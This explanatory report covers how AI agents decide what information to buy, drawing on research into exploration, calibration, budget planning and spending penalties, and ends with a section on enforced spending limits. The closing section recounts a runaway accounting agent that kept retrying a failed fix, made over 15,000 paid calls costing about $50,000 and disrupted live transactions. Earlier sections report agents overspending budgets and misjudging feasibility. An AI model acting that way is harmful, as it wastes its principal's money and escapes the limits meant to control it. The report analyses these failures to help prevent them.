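| Method | Mathematics | Factual questions | Over 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy a prediction | 0.117 | 0.150 | 0.393 |
| Buy every prediction | 0.128 | 0.141 | 2.356 |
| Buy predictions for the closest contenders | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.389 |
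| Pandora's Router | 0.105 | 0.118 | 0.386 |

On the factual questions, the router spent less than half as much on predictions as the method that bought every prediction, and it chose models nearly as well.

The most informative comparison is with the closest contenders method, which checks models whose rough scores are nearly tied for first. It did almost as well as the router on two of the three tasks, but the researchers gave it the same number of checks that the router had selected. When they spread that number of checks at random, the results were much worse (0.175 on mathematics). So a simple rule for what to check may be good enough, provided that something else determines how much checking is worthwhile.

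The method also needs a record of past questions with known results. An agent that uses many models every day will have one, but an agent making a one-off purchase will not.

In a second version, Fisch and colleagues let each model's operator decide whether to pay for a better estimate before bidding to answer a question. When rivals' estimates were inaccurate, a bidder that weighed this decision increased its own profit but made the overall allocation of questions worse, because it turned down overpriced questions it would have answered best.

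### Paying before looking

Unlike Pandora, who knows the odds for every box, a buyer of information often has to guess them, because a seller who shows the information has already given it away. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1962 essay on the economics of invention. It compares the problem to the used-car market, where sellers know more than buyers about quality and buyers' suspicion can drive good cars out.

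Rahaman and colleagues suggest that a language model can be made to forget a report it has read, which a human expert cannot promise to do. In their simulated market, a buyer's agent posts a question and a budget, and sellers' agents reply with whole passages and their prices. The buyer's agent reads the most relevant passages, pays for those it wants, and forgets the rest. It can use what it bought to ask follow-up questions, and its final answer may draw only on passages it has paid for.

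The researchers stocked the market with passages from 725 research papers about language models and wrote 110 questions with the help of a model. For each question, they knew of one passage that contained a good answer. They compared agents that could read a passage before buying with agents that saw only the paper and section titles. Reading first made Llama 2 70B buy only the right passage about 18% more often, compared with increases of 17% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-3.5.

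When Llama 2 bought by title alone, its answers stopped improving after it had spent about $50 in the market's play money, but they kept improving beyond that if it could read before buying. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 it agreed with two human judges about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

When two passages contained the same information at different prices, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 often chose poorly, for example by buying both or buying the more expensive one. They did better when the prompt asked them to simulate a debate between one character who wanted the best information and another who objected to overspending. Llama 2 also tended to avoid cheap passages, and the order of the passages influenced all three models. These models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current agents from the size of their errors.

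A more lasting difficulty is who controls the memory. The scheme works only if the marketplace runs the buyer's agent or can prove that the agent keeps no copy. A seller has no such assurance about an agent that runs on the buyer's computers.

Even perfect forgetting may not protect the seller, because the agent's decision can reveal what it read. In the supplier case, only a flagged report would change the decision to sign, so an agent that could read first would buy only the flagged reports. Its principal could then infer from a refusal that the report was clear, without paying for it, and the seller would be paid for only 26% of the reports it showed. The seller could charge a small fee for each reading, but then the agent would again be paying before it looked.

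### Trying a new vendor

An agent that buys the same kind of information every day can learn from experience which vendors are good. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, and trying an unfamiliar machine means giving up a play on the one that has paid best so far.

Suppose a new data vendor offers a trial that costs $40. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the vendor would save the principal $5 on every later query, and the trial would show whether it does. The expected saving is 0.3 × $5 = $1.50 per query, so the trial has a positive expected net gain only if at least 27 queries remain. That gain is $150 − $40 = $110 with 100 queries left, but with 20 left the trial loses $10 on average.

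An agent that considers only its next query will never take the trial, since it would pay $40 for an expected saving of $1.50. The agent needs to know roughly how many queries remain, and often only the principal knows that. An estimate of the average number is enough here, because the expected saving rises in proportion to the number of queries.

The number of queries should also include those from the principal's other agents. If ten agents have five queries each, none of them should buy the trial for itself. But if they share what they learn, one trial serves all 50 queries and is worth $35 after its cost. If all ten bought it separately, the principal would lose $325 on average.

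In most real cases the agent can't settle a vendor's quality with one trial, and every ordinary purchase gives it a little more evidence. Two standard methods handle this:

- The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule gives each vendor a score equal to its average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. A common form of the bonus is *C* × √(log *t* / *N*), where *t* is the number of purchases so far, *N* is the number from this vendor, and *C* controls how much the agent explores. The agent buys from the vendor with the highest score.
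- Thompson sampling draws a random guess at each vendor's quality from the agent's current beliefs, then picks the vendor with the highest guess. The agent tries uncertain vendors often at first and less often as the evidence accumulates.

Researchers usually judge such methods by their regret, which is how much less the method earned than it would have by always choosing the best option.

### What a fixed budget does to the price

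With a fixed budget, a purchase uses up money that could have bought something better later. *Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) presents a general model of this problem. Each choice brings a reward and uses one or more limited resources, such as money and time, and the process ends when any of them runs out. The agent does not know the average reward or resource use of any option in advance.

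The effect of the budget is easier to see when the agent already knows what each source is worth. Suppose it has 1,000 queries to answer and $600 to spend. For each query it can use a detailed source, which costs $1.00 and is worth $3.00, or a basic source, which costs $0.20 and is worth $1.20.

| Plan | Money spent | Queries answered | Value minus price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed source until the money runs out | $600 | 600 | $1,200 |
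| Basic source throughout | $200 | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| Detailed source for 500, basic for 500 | $600 | 1,000 | $1,500 |

Mixing the two sources works better than using either alone. An agent that made every purchase worth more than its price would use the detailed source every time and leave 400 queries unanswered.

Switching one query from the basic to the detailed source costs an extra $0.80 and brings an extra $1.00 after paying for the queries. An extra dollar in the budget would therefore add 1.00/0.80 = $1.25 in net value, which is the scarcity price of each dollar, on top of its face value. In the best mixture, both sources are equally attractive after subtracting this scarcity price. The detailed source gives $2.00 − 1.00 × $1.25 = $0.75, and the basic one gives $1.00 − 0.20 × $1.25 = $0.75.

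Suppose the agent is offered an additional check that costs $1 and is worth $2. With unlimited money, the agent should buy it. With $600, it should decline, because the check brings a net gain of $1.00, less than the $1.25 the same dollar would bring elsewhere. If the budget were $1,000 or more, enough to use the detailed source for every query, an extra dollar would no longer help with the queries and the scarcity price would fall to zero. A high scarcity price is therefore a sign to the principal that the budget is too small.

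A real agent has to learn the values and the scarcity price at the same time. One algorithm by Badanidiyuru and colleagues keeps a price for each resource and adjusts it as it goes. In each round it optimistically estimates every option's reward and consumption, then chooses the option with the most estimated reward per unit of cost at current prices.

With *m* options, a smallest budget of *B* and a best achievable total of OPT, the algorithm's regret is at most about √(*m* × OPT) + OPT × √(*m*/*B*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The budget is measured in units of the most that a single choice can consume. As a share of OPT, the second term halves each time the budget quadruples. Learning can therefore use up a larger share of the achievable total when the budget is small, and an agent that can afford only a few dozen purchases may do better with a short list of vendors that someone has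 already tested. The guarantee assumes that the options do not change over time, so it would not hold if a vendor attracted buyers with good data and then let the quality fall.

### How well language models explore

A language model could apply these methods, but it may not do so unprompted. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested language models on bandit problems with 32 prompt designs. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that only one design produced reliable exploration. That design used GPT-4, asked the model to reason step by step, and gave it a summary of past results that other software had prepared.

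The wording of the goal can also affect how well a model chooses. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on problems with three and five options. Some prompts asked the model to maximise its total reward by choosing the option with the highest chance of success, while others asked it to maximise the reward by *finding out* which option that was. The models had lower regret with the second wording, and GPT-4 did best. With two options, GPT-4 was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling when the success rates differed by at least 40 percentage points, but it struggled when they differed by 20.

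Gurjar and colleagues found a more extreme failure in Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They gave it 500 rounds to find the best option and repeated the test 20 times. At its most predictable setting, the model chose the best option in only 10% of rounds, compared with 82% for UCB. In 90% of runs, it never chose the best option in the second half. These figures are consistent with the model picking an option at the start of each run and never switching.

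More randomness in the model's output raised the share to 67.5%. The paper's own method, DORA, reached 70.3%. DORA has the model list several actions, scores them by the probability the model assigns to each, and gradually shifts from varied choices to the highest-scoring ones. Its regret was 28.7, compared with 90.0 for the model at its most predictable and 17.6 for UCB.

Training can improve results without producing careful exploration. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, on bandit problems that lasted 50 rounds, then tested them on problems of up to 300 rounds. One training method rewarded the model for making the same choice as UCB. The table shows results for the 7B model over 64 runs with five options. The greedy rule always chooses the option with the best average so far.

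| Method | Average reward | Rounds choosing the best option | Runs that never chose it after round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0% |
| Model trained to match UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 9.4% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 71.7% | 25.0% |

The trained model earned slightly more than UCB on average but gave up on the best option in twice as many runs (six against three, too few for the exact ratio to mean much). A possible explanation is that in 98% of its responses, the model's written reasoning used a version of the UCB formula in which the uncertainty bonus depended only on how often it had tried that option. The real formula also slowly raises the bonus for a neglected option until the agent tries it again. Without that increase, one streak of bad luck can make the agent permanently abandon a good vendor.

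The untrained model, by contrast, explored too much. Over 300 rounds, it chose the option that looked best at the time in only 65% of rounds, compared with 95% for UCB. A principal who has heard that language models explore too little could make this kind of agent worse by telling it to experiment more.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) contains the experiment closest to buying information, because it separates gathering evidence from using it. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons occasionally unavailable, and then has to identify the one that shows red 90% of the time. The presses earn nothing, so they are useful only as evidence.

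Forty-six people played 100 games each, and a wide range of models, including several from the GPT-5 family, played at least 1,400 each. A perfect player would succeed in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, and the best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well. The researchers then worked out how much of each player's shortfall came from choosing poor evidence and how much from drawing the wrong conclusion from it.

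Letting the models reason for longer reduced the loss from wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the loss from poorly chosen evidence by only 3.0. Although several models drew conclusions at least as well as people, every model was worse than people at choosing evidence, and that difference was statistically significant in all but one of the conditions tested. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had already seen.

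So an agent may read a report expertly and still be poor at choosing which report to buy. The presses were free, however, so the experiment does not show whether the models would have spent too much or too little. *Calibrate-Then-Act*, another 2026 study, gave language models a version of Pandora's problem in which looking had a cost. Newer models have since overtaken the GPT-5 family and may choose evidence better.

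For repeated purchases, the agent can use ordinary code to choose a source instead of relying on the language model's judgment. UCB, Thompson sampling and Pandora's rule each take only a few lines. The model trained to match UCB often made mistakes with the logarithm in UCB's formula, which a program would have calculated correctly. It makes sense for the language model to estimate the odds and payoffs, for a program to record the results and choose the next source, and for the principal to say how many queries are still to come.

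## Why agents buy too much or too little, and what corrects it

A program that applies the buying rules still relies on the language model to estimate what information the agent already has, what a source will add and what the rest of the task will cost. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found large errors in these estimates and showed that training can lead an agent to put the wrong value on money. Agents may also try too few sources, as the bandit tests showed, but the problems below can arise even with a single seller.

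### The agent does not know what it already knows

An agent wastes the fee when it looks up a fact it could have recalled correctly, and it skips lookups it needs when it overestimates the accuracy of its memory. To avoid both mistakes, it needs an accurate estimate of how often its unaided answers are right. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions about little-known facts. The model could answer from memory or first retrieve relevant passages.

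A right answer from memory earned 1 point. A right answer after a lookup earned only γ points, where γ was a number between 0.1 and 0.65 that varied from question to question. A low γ therefore meant an expensive lookup. If *p*(memory) is the chance of being right without the lookup and *p*(lookup) is the chance of being right after it, the model should retrieve when:

*p*(lookup) × γ ≥ *p*(memory)

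The model answered 22.6% of questions correctly from memory and 57.8% when it always retrieved. With γ at 0.5, a lookup is worth 0.578 × 0.5 = 0.289 points, so the model should retrieve unless its chance of answering correctly from memory is above 28.9%.

The principal owes a real fee even if the answer is wrong, so the agent should buy when the increase in its chance of being right, multiplied by the value of a right answer, exceeds the fee. If a right answer is worth $1 and a lookup costs 10 cents, this model should look up anything it has less than a 47.8% chance of answering correctly without it.

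Either rule requires a good estimate of *p*(memory), and the model's stated confidence was a very bad one. When answers were grouped by stated confidence, the average gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right, called the expected calibration error, was 0.618. A consistently overconfident model that is right 23% of the time would have an error that large if its stated confidence averaged about 84%.

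Ding and colleagues corrected the confidence figures with isotonic regression. This method uses past questions with known answers to replace each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level, while keeping the figures in the same order. The error fell to 0.029. They then put the corrected figure in the model's prompt.

| Method | Questions looked up | Right answers | Average reward |
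|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model with reasoning off | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning on | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Reasoning on, corrected confidence in the prompt | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

With reasoning off, the model looked up nearly everything, however many points a lookup took away. Yet an agent that believed it was 84% likely to be right would have looked up nothing, since a lookup was never worth more than about 0.38 points. The model's stated confidence seems to have had little effect on how often it looked things up.

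With reasoning on, the model tended to answer if it produced a plausible candidate and to retrieve otherwise. It rarely put a number on its confidence or weighed that number against the cost of retrieval. With the corrected figures, it retrieved slightly more often overall, but mainly when lookups cost little. Reward rose slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293. Turning reasoning on had produced a gain about four times as large.

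The method did far better on a version of Pandora's problem in which the odds were exact. One of three boxes held a prize worth 1. The model could guess a box or check one first, and each check multiplied the eventual prize by γ. The optimal policy is to guess once one box's probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box. The model followed this policy in 94% of cases with the odds in its prompt, and in 23% without them.

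Much of that gap is unsurprising, because the best choice depends on odds that the second group of prompts left out. But even with the odds, the model followed the policy in only 20% of cases when it could not reason. In one such case, the boxes had probabilities of 4%, 68% and 28%, and each check cut the prize by 80%. The model should have guessed the second box immediately, for an expected prize of 0.68. Instead it checked the 4% box and then the 68% box, found both empty, and won the remaining 0.04 from the third.

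Training did not teach the model to weigh costs either. Ding and colleagues trained it to read data files in unknown formats, using ordinary reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. The model could pay for tests that each revealed one detail of the format, or pay to run its code and see whether it worked. It learned to always test first, even when running the code was cheaper than a test.

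The file names contained clues to the format. When a small predictor turned those clues into explicit odds, the trained model began to vary its approach with the costs. The gain was again small, from 0.259 to 0.268, and was statistically significant only in the two of four cost settings where running the code cost no more than a test.

Training with poor odds can be worse than training with none. When the researchers replaced the predictor's odds with equal odds for every format, the average reward was 0.251, slightly below what ordinary training had achieved without odds. When they supplied odds that put 95% confidence on wrong formats, the average reward fell to 0.203.

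The same correction could help the agent that was 99% sure of its supplier. If the principal's records show that only 80% of the suppliers the agent rated this highly were sound, the agent should use 80% when it decides whether to buy the background report. But the principal mostly learns how suppliers turn out by signing with them. Its records will contain little about the ones the agent rejected, so they are more useful for detecting overconfidence than excessive caution.

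### The agent expects to finish sooner than it will

Some purchases are worthwhile only if the agent can afford the ones that follow. Suppose an answer is worth $1,000 and an agent expects to need two company filings, at $300 each, to find it. In fact it needs four. After buying two, the agent should carry on, because another $600 will get an answer worth $1,000, but the principal still ends up $200 worse off than if the agent had never started. With a budget of $900, the principal loses all $900, because the agent runs out of money after the third filing and has no answer.

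In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell how much more they will need. They gave five models four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that required several searches, repairing real software, and managing a simulated warehouse. The budget for the first three was in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes and developers pay for. The warehouse budget covered money, time and storage space.

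The researchers separated the estimates from the work by replaying recorded runs:

1. The model attempts the task with no budget limit while software records every turn and its cost.
2. The researchers show the same model the record up to the end of a given turn, together with the spending so far and a fixed budget.
3. The model gives a range for how much more it will need, or replies that finishing within the budget is impossible.
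4. The researchers repeat this for every turn except the last (with a sample of turns for the long software runs), and compare each reply with what actually happened.

If the model had made its estimates during the run, the tokens it used to make them would have added to the cost it was predicting.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget, and mostly changed their answer only in the final fifth.

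The most capable model may not budget best. On the search questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 75.8%, but its estimated ranges for the remaining cost contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded slightly less often, at 71.1%, but its ranges contained the true figure 36.5% of the time. Across all tasks, success and the ability to judge feasibility were only weakly correlated, at about 0.35.

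Even these poor estimates were good enough to save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each run had ended the first time the model answered "impossible":

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False alarms, as a share of checks on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
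| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

Stopping early would have reduced the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify that loss depends on how much a success is worth. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail, each failed run costs $5, and stopping early halves that cost. The principal saves $100. If stopping early also loses three successes, it is worthwhile only when each success is worth less than about $33. Stopping early may be fine for routine lookups, but an agent investigating a $30,000 risk should consult the principal before it gives up.

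The savings are also somewhat optimistic. They leave out the tokens needed to ask for an estimate after every turn. They were near zero on the search questions, where most models needed only two to four turns, and among the largest in the warehouse, where the researchers had chosen the targets so that half the runs would fail.

Training can partly improve the estimates. On the box puzzle, supervised fine-tuning on worked examples raised a small model's accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. Even after further training with rewards, though, its ranges contained the true cost only 47% of the time. Models that learned to estimate on one task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another.

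Because the bias is consistently in one direction, a principal can use its own records to correct some of it. If past investigations cost 1.5 times what the agent predicted, the agent should multiply its next prediction by 1.5 before deciding whether to start.

### Training charges the wrong price for spending

An agent can estimate everything correctly and still buy badly if its training taught it that money is worth more or less than it really is. Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent with this reward:

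reward = payoff − *k* × cost

If the payoff and the cost are both measured in the principal's dollars, *k* should be 1, because a dollar spent on research is worth the same to the principal as a dollar lost on a bad contract. The cost should include the dollar value of delay and of the principal's attention, or the agent will learn to ignore them.

An agent that maximises this reward buys a report whenever its value exceeds *k* times its cost. The supplier report, worth $4,600, shows what happens when *k* is wrong:

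| *k* | Most the agent will pay | Offered the report at $5,000 | Offered the report at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any price | Buys, and the principal loses $400 | Buys |
| 1 | $4,600 | Declines | Buys, and the principal gains $3,600 |
| 5 | $920 | Declines | Declines, and the principal forgoes $3,600 |

With *k* = 0, the $5,000 report appears to add $4,600 for nothing. With *k* = 5, the $1,000 report appears to cost $5,000.

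A developer is unlikely to choose *k* = 5 on purpose, but may do so without noticing, because most training rewards are in points rather than money. Suppose training gives one point for a right answer and deducts a tenth of a point for each search. If a right answer is worth $1 to the principal, the agent has learned to treat a search as costing 10 cents. If a search actually costs one cent, *k* is 10. For a principal who values a right answer at $100, the agent treats the same search as costing $10, so *k* is 1,000. The agent would buy far too few searches for either principal, and no single penalty would suit both.

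A fixed budget justifies a higher *k*. In the earlier example with 1,000 queries and $600, each dollar had a scarcity price of $1.25 on top of its face value, so the agent should have counted it as $2.25. But that figure applies only to that budget and workload, so an agent trained to use it would underspend once the principal had more money.

*MASH* (Gul, Cardie and Goyal, 2025), first titled *Pay-Per-Search Models are Abstention Models*, shows how much the penalty matters. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to answer factual questions with a search tool. A right answer earned 1 point, multiplied by a factor that shrank if the model searched more than it needed to. The strictest version gave no points if the model searched on a question that it had answered correctly from memory in another attempt.

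The results below are for Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions:

| Penalty for searching | Answered without a search | Searches per question | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.2% | 1.00 | 59.8% |
| Strict | 36.4% | 0.64 | 56.4% |

The strictly trained model was good at choosing when to search. It was right on 57.4% of the questions it answered from memory and 55.8% of those it looked up. A model trained without any search tool was right on only 26.0% of all the questions. Gul and colleagues consider this the better result because the model tends to search when it does not know the answer.

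A principal might disagree. For every 100 questions, the strict penalty saved 36 searches but led to about 3.4 fewer right answers. If a right answer is worth $1, the penalty is worthwhile only when a search costs more than about 9.5 cents. At one cent per search, the model that searched every time would serve the principal better.

Even a well-chosen penalty can fail if the model never tries the alternatives during training. On two sets of harder questions, which needed facts from several documents, strict penalties made the model stop searching altogether, and on one set it answered only about 10% of questions correctly. Gul and colleagues prevented this by first training the model on 1,000 examples with a randomly chosen number of searches, from zero to two. The model trained with strict penalties then answered 46% of the same questions correctly.

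The opposite failure appeared when a helper that always supplied the right answer replaced the search engine. Within 50 training steps, the model was asking for help on every question, whatever the penalty. It was rarely right from memory at that stage, so asking was the easiest way to earn points, and it never learned which answers it already knew.

After this training, if the developer takes the search tool away, the model's attempts to search show which questions it cannot answer. The strictly trained model tried to search on 85% of the questions that the untrained model always got wrong, but on only 19% of those the untrained model always got right. A principal could use the same test to see what an agent would try to buy before giving it any money.

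A more flexible solution is to train the agent to read the price from its instructions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for ambiguous questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. The assistant could guess, give both answers, or ask which team the user meant. Its reward was its accuracy on a 100-point scale, minus the penalties stated in the prompt for asking and for each word of the answer.

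The assistant should ask when the reply would raise its expected accuracy by more than the charge. To teach this, the researchers simulated many conversations for each question under nine combinations of charges. They found which sequence of actions earned the most on average under each combination, then trained the model on the best examples of that sequence.

The model was Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024. Before this training, it handled the charges badly even though the prompt explained them. On one of the two sets of questions, it asked for clarification more often as the charge for asking rose. Its average reward on the ambiguous questions in that set was −34.5, or −20.1 if it reasoned first. Always answering directly earned 1.3.

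The trained model earned 6.6, compared with 15.8 for the best sequence of actions chosen in hindsight. It asked less often as the charge increased, and at charges not used in training, its behavior fell between its responses to the nearest charges that were. Berant and colleagues show that one model can learn to serve principals who face different prices, which a penalty built into the reward cannot achieve.

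### The agent does not plan for later costs

An agent that considers one purchase at a time may use up its budget before it reaches the most important one. It may also pay repeatedly for a cheap source that usually fails. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found both problems in agents given 765 tasks that required outside tools. Each task came with about 20 tools, a budget of 50 units and a random price of 5 to 50 units per tool use.

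Putting the prices and a running total in the prompt helped, but not enough. GPT-4.1 mini still exceeded the budget in 32.8% of tasks, and GPT-5 nano, which reasons before it acts, did so in 12.4%. The researchers' solution, INTENT, checks the agent's whole plan before each purchase:

1. The agent proposes a tool to use next.
2. A second model, trained on records of past tool use, simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every tool worked as intended. This reveals which other tools the agent expects to buy.
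3. The second model also estimates each tool's chance of giving the agent what it wants. INTENT divides the tool's price by that chance to allow for repeated attempts.
4. INTENT adds up the adjusted prices and multiplies the total by a factor that sets how cautious to be. If the result fits the remaining budget, the purchase goes ahead.
5. Otherwise INTENT blocks the purchase and shows the agent the simulated plan, with the chances of success, so that it can find a better one.

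Suppose an agent with 50 units plans to use a web search that costs 8 and then a filings database that costs 15, for a total of 23. If the search works 25% of the time and the database 75% of the time, their adjusted prices are 32 and 20. The adjusted total is 52, so INTENT would block the plan at a caution factor of 1. A premium data service that costs 24 and works 96% of the time has a higher price than the search but a lower adjusted price, 25. Using it instead of the search reduces the adjusted total to 45.

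The table shows the share of tasks that each approach solved:

| Approach | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| No price information | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Prices and running total in the prompt | 30.9% | 48.5% |
| Search that drops any path over the budget | 44.9% | 57.2% |
| One simulation of the plan, without adjusted prices | 58.9% | 71.4% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 76.0% |

Part of INTENT's advantage over prompting comes from enforcing the budget, which the third approach also does. Planning ahead accounts for most of the rest, and adjusting the prices adds about five points. Agents using INTENT also spent less than the prompted agents, averaging 24.9 units compared with 43.4 when both used GPT-4.1 mini.

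INTENT used about three times as many tokens as prompting alone, which makes it a poor choice for one-cent purchases. Dividing the price by the chance of success also assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed. If a database does not hold the filing, repeated attempts will not find it. The prices were also random, so a high price did not indicate a better tool, whereas in a real market it might.

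INTENT also checks only whether the agent can afford its plan, so it would allow an agent with 50 units to spend 45 on an answer worth 5. To prevent that, the agent must compare the plan's adjusted cost with both the money it has left and the value of the answer.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called the Budget-Aware Value Tree. The agent keeps several lines of inquiry open and chooses which one to pursue after each real search, without simulating future purchases. The same language model proposes the searches and scores their results. It scores how much the latest search added because models tend to be overconfident when they judge their overall progress. If a search adds nothing, the agent tries a different approach.

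The method becomes more selective as the money runs out. It chooses each line of inquiry with a probability proportional to its score raised to the power 1/*r*, where *r* is the share of the budget that remains. Suppose one line scores twice as high as the only alternative. The agent picks it about 67% of the time with the whole budget left, 80% with half left, and 97% with a fifth left.

Li and colleagues tested this method on four sets of questions that required several searches, comparing it with running separate attempts until the budget ran out and taking the most common answer. With at most 5 searches per question, the model GPT-OSS-20B matched the reference answer exactly on 33.8% of questions using this method and 19.4% using separate attempts. Separate attempts needed 20 searches to reach 33.4%.

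A further test, with 10 searches, shows that keeping several lines open helped only when the agent had a good way to choose among them. Separate attempts reached 26.8%. Keeping several lines open but choosing among them at random reduced this to 21.5%. Using the scores to choose raised it to 30.9%, and also taking the remaining budget into account raised it to 38.8%.

Separate attempts are a weak baseline when they have only five searches to share. The method also normally keeps searching until the budget is gone, even after it has found an answer, in case it finds a better one. That is sensible if the principal has already paid for the searches and cannot use them for anything else. If each search costs money, the agent needs a separate rule for when to stop, because otherwise it will normally spend whatever budget it is given.

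### What a deployer can do without retraining

Most principals cannot retrain the model they use, but they can give it the numbers it needs. For the supplier decision, the agent's instructions might read:

> Signing earns about $10,000 if the supplier is sound and loses about $30,000 if it is not. So far, 80% of the suppliers you rated as almost certainly sound were sound. The $400 background report flags 90% of unsound suppliers and 10% of sound ones. You have $900 left for research, and the company keeps whatever you do not spend. Before each purchase, write down which result would change your decision. If none would, do not buy. After each purchase, estimate the lowest and highest cost of finishing, or write "impossible". If you write "impossible", or if the highest cost is more than you have left or more than the answer is worth, stop and tell me what you have found.

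The first paragraph gives the stakes, prices, remaining budget and measured success rates. The second gives the stop rule, which uses the top of the agent's range because the models Lin and colleagues tested usually guessed too low.

The principal can measure the success rates by giving the agent past questions with known answers, first without the paid source and then with it, and asking for its confidence each time. Suppose that without the source, the agent is right 60% of the time when it claims at least 90% confidence and 35% of the time when it claims less, and that the source raises both figures to 80%. If a right answer is worth $1, a lookup adds 20 cents of value in the first group and 45 cents in the second. At 30 cents per lookup, the agent should buy only when it claims less than 90% confidence.

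These measurements are rough unless the principal has plenty of past cases. With 30 questions in a group, a measured accuracy of 60% is consistent with a true accuracy of about 42% to 78%. The principal should also repeat the test when it changes models, since the old corrections may no longer apply.

An agent should have reasoning turned on for any purchase large enough to justify the cost of reasoning. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, the model made little use of the odds when reasoning was off. For one-cent lookups, following a fixed rule is still cheaper than reasoning about each purchase.

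The principal should not assume that the agent will use the numbers just because they are in the prompt. Gemma 2 9B asked more questions as they became more expensive, and newer models may have subtler versions of the same fault. A quick check is to give the agent the same task twice, with the report priced at $4 and then at $40,000, and see whether it still buys. Instructions also cannot guarantee that an agent stays within its budget. GPT-4.1 mini overspent in almost a third of tasks even though it was given the prices and a running total, so software outside the model has to enforce the limit.

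## Setting spending limits and approval thresholds

Software outside the model can restrict an agent's spending by refusing any payment that would exceed a spending limit, or by holding any payment above an approval threshold until the principal consents. A limit takes little effort to enforce and works instantly, but it blocks good purchases as well as bad ones. Approval lets the principal judge the purchase, but it takes time and works only if they review the request carefully.

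### What each kind of limit stops

| Limit | Example | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per purchase | No payment over $500 | One badly overpriced report | A cheap purchase repeated thousands of times |
| Per task | $1,000 to investigate one supplier | An investigation that costs more than the decision is worth | Waste spread over many tasks |
| Per period | $2,000 a day | Heavy spending across all tasks, including by a thief | Steady waste below the limit |
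| Purchases per minute | 30 | A fast loop, before it has cost much | A slow loop |
| By seller or category | Listed data vendors only, no subscriptions | Payments to unknown sellers, or for things other than information | Useless purchases from good sellers |
| Expiry date | Authority ends on 31 March | Spending by an agent that everyone has forgotten | Anything before that date |

A principal usually needs several kinds of limit at once. An agent with only a $500 limit per purchase can spend any amount by making more purchases. A limit per task is also easy to exceed by accident, because agents often divide their work among sub-agents. If ten sub-agents each receive $1,000 for the same supplier, they can spend $10,000 in total, so they should all draw on one allowance. Google's payments protocol AP2 lets a principal put such constraints into a signed mandate.

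### A limit has to halt spending

A global financial-services company used an AI agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent found a corrupted null value (a marker for missing data), and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls to online services, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions.

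The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) publicized it more widely, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it in more detail. No attacker was involved. The agent was trying to repair a record rather than acquire information, but an agent that keeps repeating a failed search could spend money in the same way.

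The calls cost about $3.30 on average, and the agent made more than four a second. A $5 limit per purchase might not have stopped any of them, but a $500 limit on the task would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, in well under a minute.

Churchill argues that many companies mistake seeing their costs for controlling them. A spending alert or a Monday-morning report can arrive after the money has been spent. The software should check the running total before each paid action and refuse any action that would exceed the limit. Microsoft Azure makes the same distinction between its own products. Its financial budgets use billing data and can notify the owner, but only after the agent has used the service. Its token limits check each request before it reaches the model and reject new requests once a caller reaches its quota for the hour, day, week, month or year.

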